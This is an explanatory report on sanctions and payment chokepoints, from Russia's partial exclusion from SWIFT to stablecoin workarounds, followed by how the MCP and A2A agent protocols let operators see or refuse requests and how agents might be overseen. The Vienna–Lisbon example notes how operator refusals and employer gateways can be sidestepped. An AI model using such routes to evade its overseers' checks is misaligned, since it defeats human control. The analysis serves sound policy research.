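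*No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Lee, Fracassi and Roukny, estimates the wider effects by comparing countries that the FATF had already evaluated with those still waiting. Evaluations raised the number of detected laundering cases by 37 per cent but had no measurable effect on fraud, drug trafficking or human trafficking. Trade between countries fell by 4 per cent, mostly in categories of goods that launderers favour, so some of the lost trade may have been criminal. Foreign direct investment rose by 8 per cent.

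Stronger controls therefore seem to detect more laundering, but evidence that they reduce the underlying crimes is lacking. They could still reduce crime by too little, or too slowly, for such a study to detect. Even that would support checking customers more carefully, not closing the accounts of a whole group. No study seems to show that de-risking itself reduces crime, while the losses to exporters are fairly well documented.

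The controls may work better against sanctions violations, where a bank can compare names with a list. Borchert and colleagues suggest that high fines have largely prevented such violations by banks since the BNP Paribas case, while fines for failures to control money laundering have kept rising. The lack of new sanctions cases could also mean that banks have become better at hiding violations.

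## 2014–2026: Russia is partly excluded and other payment routes grow

In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union removed ten large Russian banks from SWIFT but left others connected so that its members could pay for oil and gas. Payments between the removed banks and the euro area almost stopped. Russia's foreign trade continued because companies moved their payments to other banks, to the Chinese yuan and later to digital tokens. The United States then threatened the foreign banks that handled these payments, and the EU extended its bans to nearly all major Russian banks.

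### SPFS and CIPS

In September 2014, six months after Russia annexed Crimea, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution urging EU members to exclude Russia from SWIFT. SWIFT objected, citing its neutrality, and governments chose narrower sanctions, such as barring some state banks from raising money in European markets. But the threat led Russia's central bank to build its own messaging system, the System for Transfer of Financial Messages (SPFS, from its Russian initials).

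Like SWIFT, SPFS carries payment instructions, and it accepts messages in SWIFT's format. Cipriani and colleagues write that it handled about a fifth of transfers within Russia in 2021 and that institutions in 52 countries were using it by April 2022. Nölke, citing the Russian news agency TASS, instead gives 52 banks in 12 countries, which is more plausible. The central bank then stopped publishing users' names, but it later reported about 160 foreign users in 20 countries at the end of 2023.

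China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which opened in 2015, also clears and settles payments, but only in yuan. China created it mainly to promote the yuan abroad. Banks with direct access, called direct participants, send their orders straight to CIPS, and other banks go through them. For example, a bank in Almaty without a CIPS terminal sends a SWIFT message to a direct participant in Shanghai, which enters the payment into CIPS. Cipriani and colleagues report that SWIFT carried the first instruction for most CIPS transactions in 2022, and no official figure seems to have appeared since.

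CIPS handled about 80 trillion yuan (12.7 trillion dollars) in 2021 and about 175 trillion in 2024. The 2024 total came from about 8.2 million payments, roughly 33,000 per working day, whereas SWIFT carried about 17 million payment messages a day in 2020. The number of payments understates the system's importance, since the average CIPS payment was worth more than 20 million yuan. But even a Russian bank that can send messages through CIPS still needs another bank willing to deal with it.

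The 2014 sanctions also changed the currencies in which banks lent to Russia. *Sanctions and Currencies in Global Credit* (Garofalo, Rosso and Vicquéry, 2025) found that between 2014 and 2021 the dollar's share of foreign banks' claims on Russia fell from 65 to 25 per cent and the euro's share rose from 20 to 45 per cent, although the sanctions did not single out any currency. The shift reduced Russia's exposure to American banks but increased its exposure to European ones, which also had to enforce sanctions in 2022.

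### Which banks the EU removed, and which it spared

On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU, the United States and their allies agreed to remove selected Russian banks from SWIFT. An EU regulation named seven, and SWIFT disconnected them on 12 March. It disconnected three more in June, including Sberbank, which held about a third of Russian banking assets. Nölke explains that the EU had at first spared Sberbank because of its role in energy payments, and continued to spare Gazprombank, Russia's third-largest bank, for the same reason.

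The table follows the list of EU measures up to March 2023 in Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch (2024), *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data*.

| Bank | Removed from SWIFT | Assets frozen in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Rossiya, Promsvyazbank, VEB | March 2022 | February 2022 |
| VTB, Otkritie, Novikombank, Sovcombank | March 2022 | April 2022 |
| Sberbank | June 2022 | July 2022 |
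| Credit Bank of Moscow | June 2022 | December 2022 |
| Rosselkhozbank | June 2022 | No |
| Gazprombank | No | No |

Removal from SWIFT and an asset freeze have different effects. Suppose VTB had money in an account at a Frankfurt bank. From 12 March VTB could not send that bank SWIFT messages, but EU law still let it use the money, and it could request a transfer by secure fax. Once the EU froze VTB's assets in April, the Frankfurt bank had to hold the money however VTB sent its instructions, and could not accept new funds for VTB.

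In February the United States told its correspondent banks to close Sberbank's accounts and reject its payments. In April it blocked Sberbank, which meant the banks also had to freeze Sberbank's money. A licence still allowed energy payments through Sberbank and several other blocked banks until March 2025.

The freeze on the Russian central bank's reserves did not depend on payment messages either. A central bank keeps much of its foreign reserves as deposits and bonds on the books of institutions abroad, and the EU and its allies prohibited those institutions from transacting in these assets. Russia could not move the reserves already held there, although it could redirect future payments through other banks. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen put the frozen sum at 210 billion euros, according to Daily News Hungary's *EU proposes new sanctions against Russia amid Ukraine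 war*.

### What happened to euro payments

Until March 2023, banks settled about 350,000 large euro payments a day through TARGET2. Russian banks could not join it directly, so they used correspondents in Europe. Drott and colleagues had confidential records of the date, amount, and banks at each end of these payments. They compared sanctioned Russian banks with other Russian banks on the same days. Their method is much like the one Besedeš and colleagues used for German capital flows, but it compares banks by day rather than countries by month.

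Sanctions reduced payments into sanctioned banks in 2022 to an estimated 8 per cent or so of what they would otherwise have been (β = −2.466, where β is the estimated effect of sanctions). Another version of the model estimated a separate β for each type of sanction.

| Sanctions | Fall in payments received | Fall in payments sent |
|---|---|---|
| All types, 2014 | 59% | 50% |
| All types, 2022 | 92% | 92% |
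| Limits on raising capital, 2022 | 88% | 90% |
| Asset freeze, 2022 | 99% | 99% |
| Removal from SWIFT, 2022 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| After the announcement, before removal | 99% | 99% |

Drott and colleagues conclude that removal from SWIFT had the largest effect. In the last row, however, payments had already fallen by about 99 per cent while the banks could still send SWIFT messages, which makes this conclusion harder to interpret. Their European partners had stopped dealing with them, either because they expected the ban or because of other sanctions, including American ones that the study does not measure separately. As in the Iranian case, the messaging ban may have added little to what banks were already doing.

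Some of the results also depend on how the researchers group the payments. When they compared pairs of banks instead of each Russian bank's total, payments still fell by more than 99 per cent after removal from SWIFT. But the effect of limits on raising capital disappeared, and so did the average effect of the 2022 sanctions. The result for SWIFT is therefore much firmer than the 92 per cent average.

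TARGET2 data also cover only euro payments made through that system. Bandyopadhyay and Heywood (2022) studied cross-border transactions at a sample of banks and found that payments to newly sanctioned parties fell but did not reach zero. The exemptions for oil and gas had a significant effect, and some payments to Russian recipients seem to have moved elsewhere. For example, a Russian importer with an account at VTB could open another at a bank that was still connected.

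### Correspondents withdraw from unsanctioned banks too

*Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) tracks which banks had accounts with which correspondents from 2021 to 2025. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, 87 per cent of the targeted banks that listed any correspondent had one for dollars before they came under sanctions, and 28 per cent did afterwards. The share with a euro correspondent fell from 85 to 22 per cent.

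Sanctioned banks also lost yuan correspondents. Using yuan therefore did not avoid the effects of American sanctions, since a Chinese bank that clears yuan may also need dollars and so fear being sanctioned itself. Sanctioned banks that could still make dollar payments typically had to send them through chains of correspondents about a third longer to reach banks in their main trading partners.

Banks that were not under sanctions in Russia, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Myanmar also lost access to dollars, euros and pounds. Matvos and Neiman attribute this to de-risking. Drott and colleagues, however, found little sign that sanctions on some Russian banks reduced the euro payments of others. Timing may explain the difference, because the data used by Drott and colleagues end in March 2023, before the United States explicitly threatened foreign banks over Russian business.

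The unsanctioned banks turned to the yuan. In 2021 the dollar or the euro offered the shortest payment route from banks in Belarus to more than 80 per cent of foreign financial institutions, and the yuan almost never did. By 2025 the dollar and the euro together accounted for less than half of the shortest routes and the yuan for about 20 per cent, more than the dollar alone. In Russia, the yuan had overtaken the euro as the most traded foreign currency by mid-2023, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Learning Lessons From Russian Response to Financial War*.

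### The threat to foreign banks

When Nölke wrote in June 2022, the United States had not yet imposed secondary sanctions on foreign banks over their dealings with Russia, and he expected that they could lead to a confrontation with China and India. Executive Order 14114, which President Biden signed on 22 December 2023, allowed the Treasury to close or restrict a foreign bank's American correspondent accounts, or freeze its assets, if the bank handled significant transactions involving Russia's military industry. The transactions did not have to be in dollars, and the Treasury did not have to show that the bank knew what they were for.

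That last point made ordinary trade risky. A Chinese bank that received yuan for a shipment of electric motors could not easily tell whether the motors would end up in washing machines or drones. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of the military industry to include every party it had blocked under its main Russia sanctions, including Sberbank and VTB. A foreign bank could then lose its dollar accounts for handling a large payment from Sberbank, whatever the customer was buying.

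Banks responded before the Treasury had punished any of them under the order. Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, which many Chinese exporters used for sales to Russia, told customers in early 2024 that it would stop handling Russian payments. China's large state banks delayed or returned transfers, and Turkish banks closed Russian companies' accounts. The Treasury appears to have first used the new power in January 2025, when it blocked Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan.

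Turkey's exports to Russia were about a third lower in the first quarter of 2024 than a year earlier. China's exports to Russia fell by about 16 per cent in March but rose by about 4 per cent over 2024 as a whole. Other causes, such as weaker Russian demand, could explain part of the spring decline, though its timing is consistent with the order having contributed. The recovery suggests that Chinese exporters found other ways to get paid, usually slower and more expensive ones.

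One way to make payments was to use a small bank near the Russian border. A large Chinese bank, like the banks that dropped North Korean customers after 2005, has too much dollar business to risk its American accounts. But a border bank that earned 5 million dollars a year from Russian payments and only 1 million from dollar business would make more money by keeping the Russian payments, even if it were certain to lose its dollar account. Secondary sanctions therefore pushed Russian business towards the banks that American threats affect least.

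### From a messaging ban to a transaction ban

The EU and the US tried to limit the use of SPFS, Russia's alternative to SWIFT's messaging system, by threatening banks that used it. In June 2024 the EU prohibited European companies operating outside Russia from connecting to SPFS, and gave itself the power to ban dealings with foreign banks that used it. In November OFAC warned that it could impose sanctions on any foreign bank that joined. When a bank stays away, SPFS becomes less useful to the others because they can reach fewer banks through it.

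The EU lifted its measures against Yelo Bank in Azerbaijan because the bank had disconnected from the Russian systems, Commission officials said, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *EU blocks 33 Russian banks from SWIFT in 21st sanctions package*. The bank presumably valued access to the euro more than access to SPFS.

Until 2025, the EU's ban stopped SWIFT from carrying a listed Russian bank's messages, but did not by itself stop a European company from paying through that bank in another way. E&E News' *EU announces punishing sanctions targeting Russian energy and banks* reported the Commission's proposal to replace it with a "full transaction ban" and add 22 banks. Member states agreed in July 2025. The new ban forbids European companies to deal with a listed bank directly or indirectly, whichever messaging system they use, subject to some exemptions. Unlike an asset freeze, it does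 not freeze money the bank already has in Europe.

| Date | Russian banks added | EU measure |
|---|---|---|
| March and June 2022 | 10 | Removal from SWIFT |
| February 2025 | 13 | Removal from SWIFT |
| July 2025 | 22 | Transaction ban, extended to the banks above |
| October 2025 | 5 | Transaction ban |
| April 2026 | 20 | Transaction ban |
| July 2026 | 33 | Transaction ban |
| November 2026 (proposed) | About 60 | Transaction ban and removal from SWIFT |

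In addition to these bans, the EU's July 2026 measures froze the assets of 94 banks and major financial institutions, according to *21st package of sanctions* from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Officials said this put about half of Russia's banking sector under EU restrictions. On 16 November the EU added nearly 50 more banks and financial institutions to its sanctions list, according to Xinhua's *EU adds 113 individuals, entities to Russia sanctions list* (2026). An EEAS announcement describes the result in its title, *The EU extends sanctions to nearly all major Russian banks* (2026).

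A week later the Commission proposed the measures in the table's last row. Anadolu Agency's *European Commission presents latest sanctions package against Russia* (2026) quotes von der Leyen as saying that all 60 banks "will be removed from the SWIFT system", but the member states first have to agree. The EU has needed so many rounds partly because each one left some banks connected, and customers of the excluded banks could move to those still connected.

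### Small banks, netting and stablecoins

These alternatives weaken the chokepoint in different ways. A payment through a small border bank still leaves a record there, but Western governments have little power over that bank. In July 2025 the EU banned transactions with two rural banks in north-eastern China, at Heihe and Suifenhe. China responded the next month by banning dealings with two Lithuanian banks. Acting against a foreign bank can therefore harm domestic banks that had no part in the matter.

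Netting, the method behind INSTEX, removes the cross-border payment. For example, a Chinese refinery that buys Russian oil can pay a Chinese company that exports to Russia. The Chinese bank's records show only one local company paying another. Russia has an advantage that Iran lacked, because it sells China large amounts of oil and gas to balance its purchases. BeInCrypto's *EU's 20th Sanctions Package Targets Entire Russian Crypto Sector Starting May 2026* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the EU banned services that arrange such settlements for Russian customers. Enforcing the ban means finding the intermediary, since the bank records look ordinary.

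The newest route uses stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers aim to keep them equal in value to a currency. Holders can send them to one another without a correspondent bank, and some AI agents also pay in them. Stablecoin users still depend on other gatekeepers, however. Tether, which issues the most widely used stablecoin, the dollar-linked USDT, can freeze tokens at any address, and an exchange can freeze the balances it holds for customers.

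In March 2025, Tether froze USDT worth about 28 million dollars in the wallets of the Russian exchange Garantex, which suspended its services the same day. A successor, Grinex, credited former customers with A7A5, a new rouble-pegged stablecoin. A company in Kyrgyzstan issues A7A5 against rouble deposits at Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank that the EU removed from SWIFT in 2022. Tether meets the condition of legal reach in practice because it cooperates with American authorities. A7A5's issuer can also freeze tokens, but it does not meet the condition because it has no reason to freeze them at the request of American authorities.

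Few foreign suppliers want a token tied to the rouble, so a Russian importer usually has to exchange A7A5 for USDT or another currency. Western governments can still put pressure on the exchanges where this happens, and Tether can freeze the resulting USDT if it recognises the source.

By early 2026, transfers of A7A5 had exceeded 100 billion dollars, according to BeInCrypto. This total is a poor measure of trade because it counts every movement of a token, including those between an exchange's own wallets. If a token moves four times to complete one purchase, the purchase is counted four times. Only about half a billion dollars' worth of tokens was in circulation, so each token must have moved about 200 times on average.

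In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Grinex and A7, the Russian payments company behind the A7A5 token, and the EU banned transactions in the token from that November. In July 2026 the EU extended its sanctions to 14 crypto platforms in countries including Georgia, Panama and the United Arab Emirates. It also gave itself the power to ban dealings with all crypto providers in a country, which the EEAS describes as a deterrent to countries that host such platforms. If the EU used this power, it would treat honest providers like dishonest ones, much as correspondent banks do when they de-risk. In November the Commission launched a task force on crypto sanctions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports* (2026). No public estimate yet separates the effect of these measures from other changes in the market.

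### Huione and three Mexican institutions

Two American cases from 2025 show how much the threat of losing correspondent accounts depends on the target. On 25 June FinCEN named two Mexican banks, CIBanco and Intercam, and a brokerage, Vector, as money laundering concerns linked to the opioid trade. This was the first use of a 2024 law against fentanyl trafficking. The law lets FinCEN ban transfers by order, but FinCEN needs a formal regulation to close correspondent accounts under section 311.

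The order bound only American institutions, and FinCEN twice postponed the date it took effect, finally to 20 October. Mexico's regulators took over the management of all three firms within days. Customers and business partners left, other firms acquired much of the business, and CIBanco gave up its licence. As at Banco Delta Asia in Macau 20 years earlier, the announcement caused most of the damage before any ban took effect. FinCEN had accused CIBanco of processing 2.1 million dollars in payments for drug ingredients over about four years, and of helping to launder 10 million dollars for a cartel member. The bank had assets of about 7 billion dollars. Mexico's government complained that the United States had not supplied proof.

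Huione, a Cambodian group, ran a payment company, a crypto exchange and an online marketplace where fraudsters bought money laundering services. In May 2025 FinCEN proposed to cut it off from the American financial system under section 311, alleging that it had laundered at least 4 billion dollars since August 2021. The final rule, issued in October, bars American banks from holding correspondent accounts for Huione. It also requires them to take reasonable steps to keep Huione from using the correspondent accounts they hold for foreign banks.

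Much of Huione's business ran on stablecoins, which the rule could not stop directly. The group had issued its own dollar stablecoin, advertising that nobody could freeze it. The marketplace closed in May after the messaging app Telegram removed its channels, and many of its merchants moved to rivals within weeks. The payment company suspended withdrawals in December, according to press reports, but it had already lost its Cambodian licence. The correspondent ban may have contributed to its collapse but cannot explain all of it.

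Correspondent banks miss many suspect transactions even when the dollars pass through New York. Banking Exchange's *Billions in Iranian Funds Continue to Flow Through US Banks* reports that a Treasury investigation in 2026 found that the United Arab Emirates branch of Egypt's Banque Misr had facilitated 1.8 billion dollars in transactions for Iranian networks. Long payment chains make such transactions hard for American banks to recognise. The government has started a campaign against the foreign institutions involved, but some officials fear that harsh restrictions could disrupt lawful payments and weaken the system that gives the United States its influence. Matvos and Neiman found little sign of such weakening by 2025. Outside the four heavily sanctioned countries, the share of payment routes that were shortest in yuan had risen by only about one percentage point since 2021.

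## 2024–2026: how agent protocols carry a request and who can see or stop it

AI agents mostly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to reach tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets them hand tasks to one another. Both are published formats that let two parties connect directly over the internet, so agents do not need a shared carrier like SWIFT, which passes banks' messages through its own data centres. The power to watch or stop a request therefore lies with operators, the firms that run the application, the model, the tool or anything else the request passes through.

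### MCP hosts, clients and servers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. Before MCP, each pairing of an application and a tool could need its own connector, so linking 5 applications to 8 tools could take 40 connectors. With a shared format, developers adapt each application and each tool once, for a total of 13 adaptations. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) cites a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026. By July, the main MCP software kits had almost half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads are a loose measure of use, because one firm's automated tests can download the same kit many times.

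The current version of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, divides the work between a host, clients and servers (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). The host is the application that a person uses, such as a chat program. A server offers tools, such as one that searches for flights. The host creates a separate client for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server. The host keeps the full conversation and passes each server only what that server needs. By design, a server cannot read the rest of the conversation or see what other servers are doing.

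The client begins by sending a request called `tools/list`. The server replies with the name of each tool, a description in plain language and the details that the tool needs. The host shows these descriptions to the language model, and when the model picks a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request. Here is a simplified one:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "book_flight",
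    "arguments": {
      "passenger": "Mara Novak",
      "flight": "XY123",
      "date": "2026-12-18"
    },
    "clientInfo": { "name": "TripDesk", "version": "2.1" }
  }
}
```

A SWIFT message for a customer's transfer has fields for the payer and the payee, but MCP has no standard field for the person or firm the agent is acting for. Mara Novak's name appears in this request only because the booking tool asks for a passenger. The `clientInfo` field names the software, but it is optional, and the sender can write anything in it. The base protocol *Overview* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) warns developers not to rely on this field for security decisions.

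The model can call a tool without a person's approval. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that developers always let a person deny a call, but a host that doesn't do this still complies with the protocol. A server can also pause a call to request more information, such as the user's confirmation of a purchase.

### Local and remote connections

A host can start a server as a program on the same computer, for example to let a model read the user's files. The two programs exchange messages inside the machine, so no network operator sees the messages. A remote server has a web address, and the client sends it each request over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use. Developers may also build their own kind of connection if they keep MCP's message format, according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of transports.

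The July 2026 version made remote requests easier to inspect. Clients must now copy the request type and tool name into headers, short labels sent ahead of the message itself. This helps organisations that route their agents' traffic through servers called gateways so that they can log, permit or block it. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* explains that a gateway previously had to open each message to learn which tool an agent was calling. It can now allow `search_flights` and block `book_flight` by reading only the headers. A server's owner can also choose other details, such as a region, for clients to copy into headers. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to reject a request if a header and the message disagree, so a client cannot get a forbidden call past the gateway by giving it a harmless label.

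These labels are useful only to someone who can read them. Remote connections normally encrypt the headers too, so a telephone company on the route sees little more than which site the agent is contacting. A gateway can read the labels because one of the two parties has sent its traffic there. A server's owner also chooses its tool names, and a name like `run` reveals almost nothing to a gateway. Banks had a similar problem with payment messages, in which a field could be filled in but still uninformative.

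The same version removed sessions, which had tied a series of requests together. Each request now stands alone, so a firm can spread the load over many machines, but sharing a connection no longer means that two requests belong to the same conversation. If a server needs to connect requests, it can issue an identifier, such as a basket number, which the model must include in each later request. Developers can also attach trace identifiers, which let a single record follow a tool call from the host through the server to whatever the server calls next, according to Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026). Trace identifiers are optional, every firm along the way has to pass them on, and they don't reveal who made the requests.

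### Permission to use a server

Authorisation is optional in MCP. A public weather server may answer anyone, but a server that handles bookings would normally require an access token, a string of characters that proves permission. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client gets one:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points the client to an authorisation server.
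2. The client opens that service's page in the user's browser, where the user logs in and agrees to the access.
3. The service issues a token that is valid for this MCP server only.
4. The client attaches the token to every request. The server must check it, and can still refuse a request that goes beyond what the token allows, such as changing a file when the user agreed only to reading.

The owner of the MCP server may run the authorisation service or leave it to a separate identity company. Either way, the service receives information about which user approved which application for which server, but later requests do not pass through it. Under the specification's now-preferred method, an application identifies itself by the web address of a document describing it, so the service can also link the application to whoever controls that address.

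Local servers do not use this procedure. They take their credentials from the computer they run on, for example a password the user has stored there.

### What the official registry checks

The MCP project opened a preview of its official server registry in September 2025. The registry lists servers and where to find them, but does not hold their code. At launch, developers had to prove they controlled a web domain or an account on the code-hosting site GitHub before publishing a server under a name based on it. The registry also checked that the software package behind a listing referred back to the same server name, which made it harder for developers to pass off someone else's package as their own.

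The registry did not check whether the code was safe. It left security scanning to the sites that distribute the packages and to companies that build their own catalogues from the list. A user can therefore learn from a listing which account published a server, but little about what the server does with their data. The registry's maintainers can remove a malicious entry, but this does not switch off the server, and a client that already has the address can still use it. Server owners also do not have to list their servers.

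### A2A cards, tasks and artifacts

Google released A2A in April 2025. An MCP tool typically performs a defined function, such as booking flight XY123, while an A2A agent accepts a task, such as arranging a trip, and works out how to do it. The agents do not have to show each other their plans, memory or tools, a principle the specification calls "opaque execution". This description follows version 1.0 of the A2A specification.

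An agent that accepts tasks publishes an agent card, a file with its name, skills, address and login requirements. The card need not name the company behind the agent. It normally sits at a standard location on the company's own website, so another agent that knows the domain can fetch it without a directory. Developers can also build a known agent's details into their software, or have the software search a registry. A2A has not defined a standard way to query registries, according to its *Agent Discovery*, so it has no single directory that could make an agent unreachable by removing it. An agent may also look for a partner in the middle of a task, which IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft for discussion among internet engineers, counts as discovery.

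Someone who tampers with a card could change the travel company's address and receive its customers' requests. To prevent this, the company can sign the card. Its software puts the text into a standard form and computes a signature with a secret key, and a client with the matching public key can then detect any change. Signing and checking are both voluntary, and AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, treats them as separate settings. A company may therefore sign a card that no client checks. A valid signature shows only that the holder of the key approved the text, and that holder could be a fraudster. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, advises developers to treat cards as untrusted input, partly because the text goes straight to a language model.

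To start a task, the client sends a message. A simplified one looks like this:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "m-1",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Book Mara Novak a return flight from Vienna to Lisbon, 18 to 22 December, for under 400 euros." }
    ]
  }
}
```

The travel company's agent can answer directly or open a numbered task. The task then moves through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed". The format also includes a "rejected" state, which gives agents a standard way to decline. The agent returns its results as artifacts, such as an itinerary in a PDF file.

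The request is ordinary prose, so a computer has to interpret it, whereas it can find the payer's name in a structured payment message by looking in the right field. Language models interpret prose well, but this costs more per message than matching a field against a list. The record may also be incomplete, because the agent that performs a task decides which messages to keep in its history. Under the specification, clients should not assume that all of them will be there. An investigator who wanted to reconstruct a booking might have to ask both companies for their logs.

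Companies can add to A2A through extensions, such as A2UI, which lets an agent describe forms and buttons for the user's application to display. A company can mark an extension as required in its agent's card, and the agent must then return an error to clients that do not support it. A travel company could in principle use this to require a verified customer name with every request. Each company would decide whether to set and enforce such a requirement, whereas SWIFT checks mandatory fields for all its members.

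### A trip from Vienna to Lisbon

Suppose that Mara, who works for a firm in Vienna, asks an assistant on her office computer to book the trip. The assistant finds a travel company's agent and sends it the A2A message above. The travel company's agent then uses MCP to call a booking tool that belongs to a reservation firm. The travel company is the server in the exchange with Mara's assistant and the host in the exchange with the booking tool. Six kinds of operator may be involved:

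- Model provider: runs the language model that an agent uses. Mara's assistant and the travel company's agent may use different ones.
- Host operator: runs the application, in this case Mara's assistant.
- Gateway operator: here Mara's employer, which routes its agents' traffic through a gateway.
- Identity service: checks logins and issues access tokens.
- Registry: lists agents or tools.
- Server owner: runs the agent or tool that receives the request. The travel company and the reservation firm both have this role.

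The table assumes that both models run on their providers' computers and that each server requires a token.

| Step | Who can read the request | Who can link it to a person or firm | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mara instructs the assistant, which consults a model | Host operator, Mara's model provider | The host operator knows Mara's account. The model provider knows the host operator, and Mara if the text names her | Host operator, model provider |
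| 2. The assistant looks for a travel agent | A registry, if it uses one, sees the search. The travel company sees that someone fetched its card | The registry, if it requires an account. The travel company sees little more than a network address | The registry can omit the company. The company can withhold its card |
| 3. The assistant obtains a token | The identity service sees which application wants access to which agent, but not the trip | The identity service knows Mara from her login | Identity service |
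| 4. The assistant sends the A2A message | Employer's gateway, travel company | The employer knows which employee's assistant sent it. The travel company has the token and the name in the text | Employer's gateway, travel company |
| 5. The travel company's agent consults its own model | Travel company, its model provider | The model provider knows the travel company, and Mara from the text | Travel company, its model provider |
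| 6. The agent calls the booking tool over MCP | Travel company, reservation firm | The reservation firm knows the travel company from its token and Mara as the passenger | Travel company, reservation firm |

For step 6, the travel company needs its own token, which a second identity service can refuse to issue. If the travel company ran the booking tool as a local program, the MCP request would not leave its computers. Paying for the ticket would involve card companies or other payment networks, some of which have begun to set their own conditions for agents.

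The operators at the start of the chain see the most. Suppose a user tells the assistant that the passenger will travel on a stolen passport. The host operator and the first model provider can read this, but the assistant may leave it out of the message to the travel company. The reservation firm then receives a name, a flight and a date. It can compare the name with a list, as a correspondent bank does, but it cannot tell that the passport is stolen.

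A refusal near the start, however, is fairly easy to get around. If one assistant turns a user away, the user can try another. An application can also run an openly published model on its own hardware, so that no outside model provider is involved. The employer's gateway stops only traffic that the employer has routed through it, so Mara could make the booking from her own phone. If a registry drops the travel company, anyone who knows the company's domain can still fetch its card. The reservation firm's refusal is harder to evade because nobody can book through its system without its consent, although another firm may sell a seat on the same flight. In this example, the operators that see the most of the request are the easiest to replace, while the reservation firm sees only a small part of it.

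Linking a request to a person can also be harder than the table suggests. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that the caller that logs in may be a coordinating service acting for many users. If the host operator used one account for all its customers and did not send Mara's name until the booking stage, the travel company's login records would show only the host operator. Correspondent banks had a similar problem when cover payments named two banks but not their customers.

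Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether someone validly gave it that authority. If the assistant books a business-class seat that Mara never wanted, the token shows that she let it use the travel company's agent, but even a complete login record would not settle whether she, her employer or the maker of the assistant should pay.

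### A format without a carrier

MCP and A2A are more like the ISO 20022 message format than like SWIFT. The US Treasury could subpoena SWIFT because SWIFT held copies of the messages. The publishers of MCP and A2A, in that role, receive no copies of other firms' traffic. A subpoena for the specifications would produce only documents that are already public. Anthropic sees a great deal of agent traffic as a model provider and as the operator of its own applications, and it would see the same traffic if another company had written MCP.

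The publishers also cannot disconnect anyone. SWIFT could remove Iran's banks because their messages had to pass through its network. The publishers of A2A could denounce the travel company or delete it from a list they controlled, but its agent could still exchange messages with any client that wanted to reach it. Publishers can influence behaviour more slowly by changing the format. The July 2026 version of MCP, for example, required tool names in headers, which gave every gateway that reads the traffic a little more information. But developers can ignore a new version, and their software will still work with anyone who supports the old one.

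A government that wants to see or stop agents' requests therefore has to deal with operators. The tens of thousands of MCP servers have many owners, none of whom sees the others' traffic. There are far fewer model providers, and each sees the requests of many applications.

The formats don't prevent a hub from forming. If most companies hired the same few firms to run their gateways, those firms could read and block much of the traffic, and the new headers make both easier. Farrell and Newman's theory would predict some concentration of this kind. But it would come from the market for gateways, models or logins, since two parties can fully comply with MCP or A2A without any of these intermediaries.

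### Other protocols, and whether they are merging

Many other agent protocols appeared in 2025 and 2026. The table leaves out those for payments.

| Protocol | Purpose | Origin or steward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) | Messages between agents | IBM, until it merged into A2A in August 2025 |
| AG-UI | Connects an agent to the screen its user sees | CopilotKit, a software company |
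| A2UI | Lets an agent describe forms and buttons for an application to draw | Began at Google |
| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | Lets agents find and identify one another without a central directory | Open-source community |
| AGNTCY | Directories, identities and messaging for groups of agents | Began at Cisco, then moved to the Linux Foundation |

The basic protocols have been merging. IBM's ACP did much the same job as A2A and lasted about five months as a separate project. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and it has since joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, where MCP has been since December 2025. More than 150 organisations support A2A, by the foundation's count. MCP and A2A remain separate formats, and an agent may need both, as the travel company's does.

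The number of specifications around MCP and A2A is still growing, especially for payments, identity and user interfaces. Both protocols now have formal ways to add extensions, so a company with a new idea can attach it to either one instead of launching a rival. This keeps basic messages compatible, but two agents that support A2A may still be unable to work together if one requires an extension that the other lacks. Public bodies could add further standards. Bucknall and colleagues report that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology have begun developing their own standards for agents.

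## 2024–2026: proposals to oversee agents through the systems they connect to

Since 2024, researchers have proposed overseeing AI agents through the services they depend on. A website, bank or cloud company would ask an agent for identification, record its actions, and slow it down or refuse its requests if something seems wrong. One proposal, by a Bank of England employee, is modelled on the controls on cross-border payments. Payments are a promising place to start because banks and card networks already have legal duties to check them, but an agent can do a lot of harm without making a payment.

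### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), published ten months before Anthropic released MCP, compared three ways of finding out where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. The first is an identifier, such as a label on each request to a booking site. The label could show only that an AI agent sent the request, or it could identify the agent and link to a record of its safety tests, past incidents and developers. The second is real-time monitoring, which suits clear rules such as a spending limit and doesn't require anyone to store the data. The third is activity logs, which help with harm that appears late, such as bias in an agent that has screened job applicants for years.

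All three are easiest for the deployer, the firm that runs an agent for its users, because it can see everything the agent receives and sends. Someone who runs an openly published model at home has no deployer. In such cases, Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could watch for very large deployments, and that tool and service providers could refuse agents without an identifier. A bank, for instance, might accept only agents from deployers it trusts.

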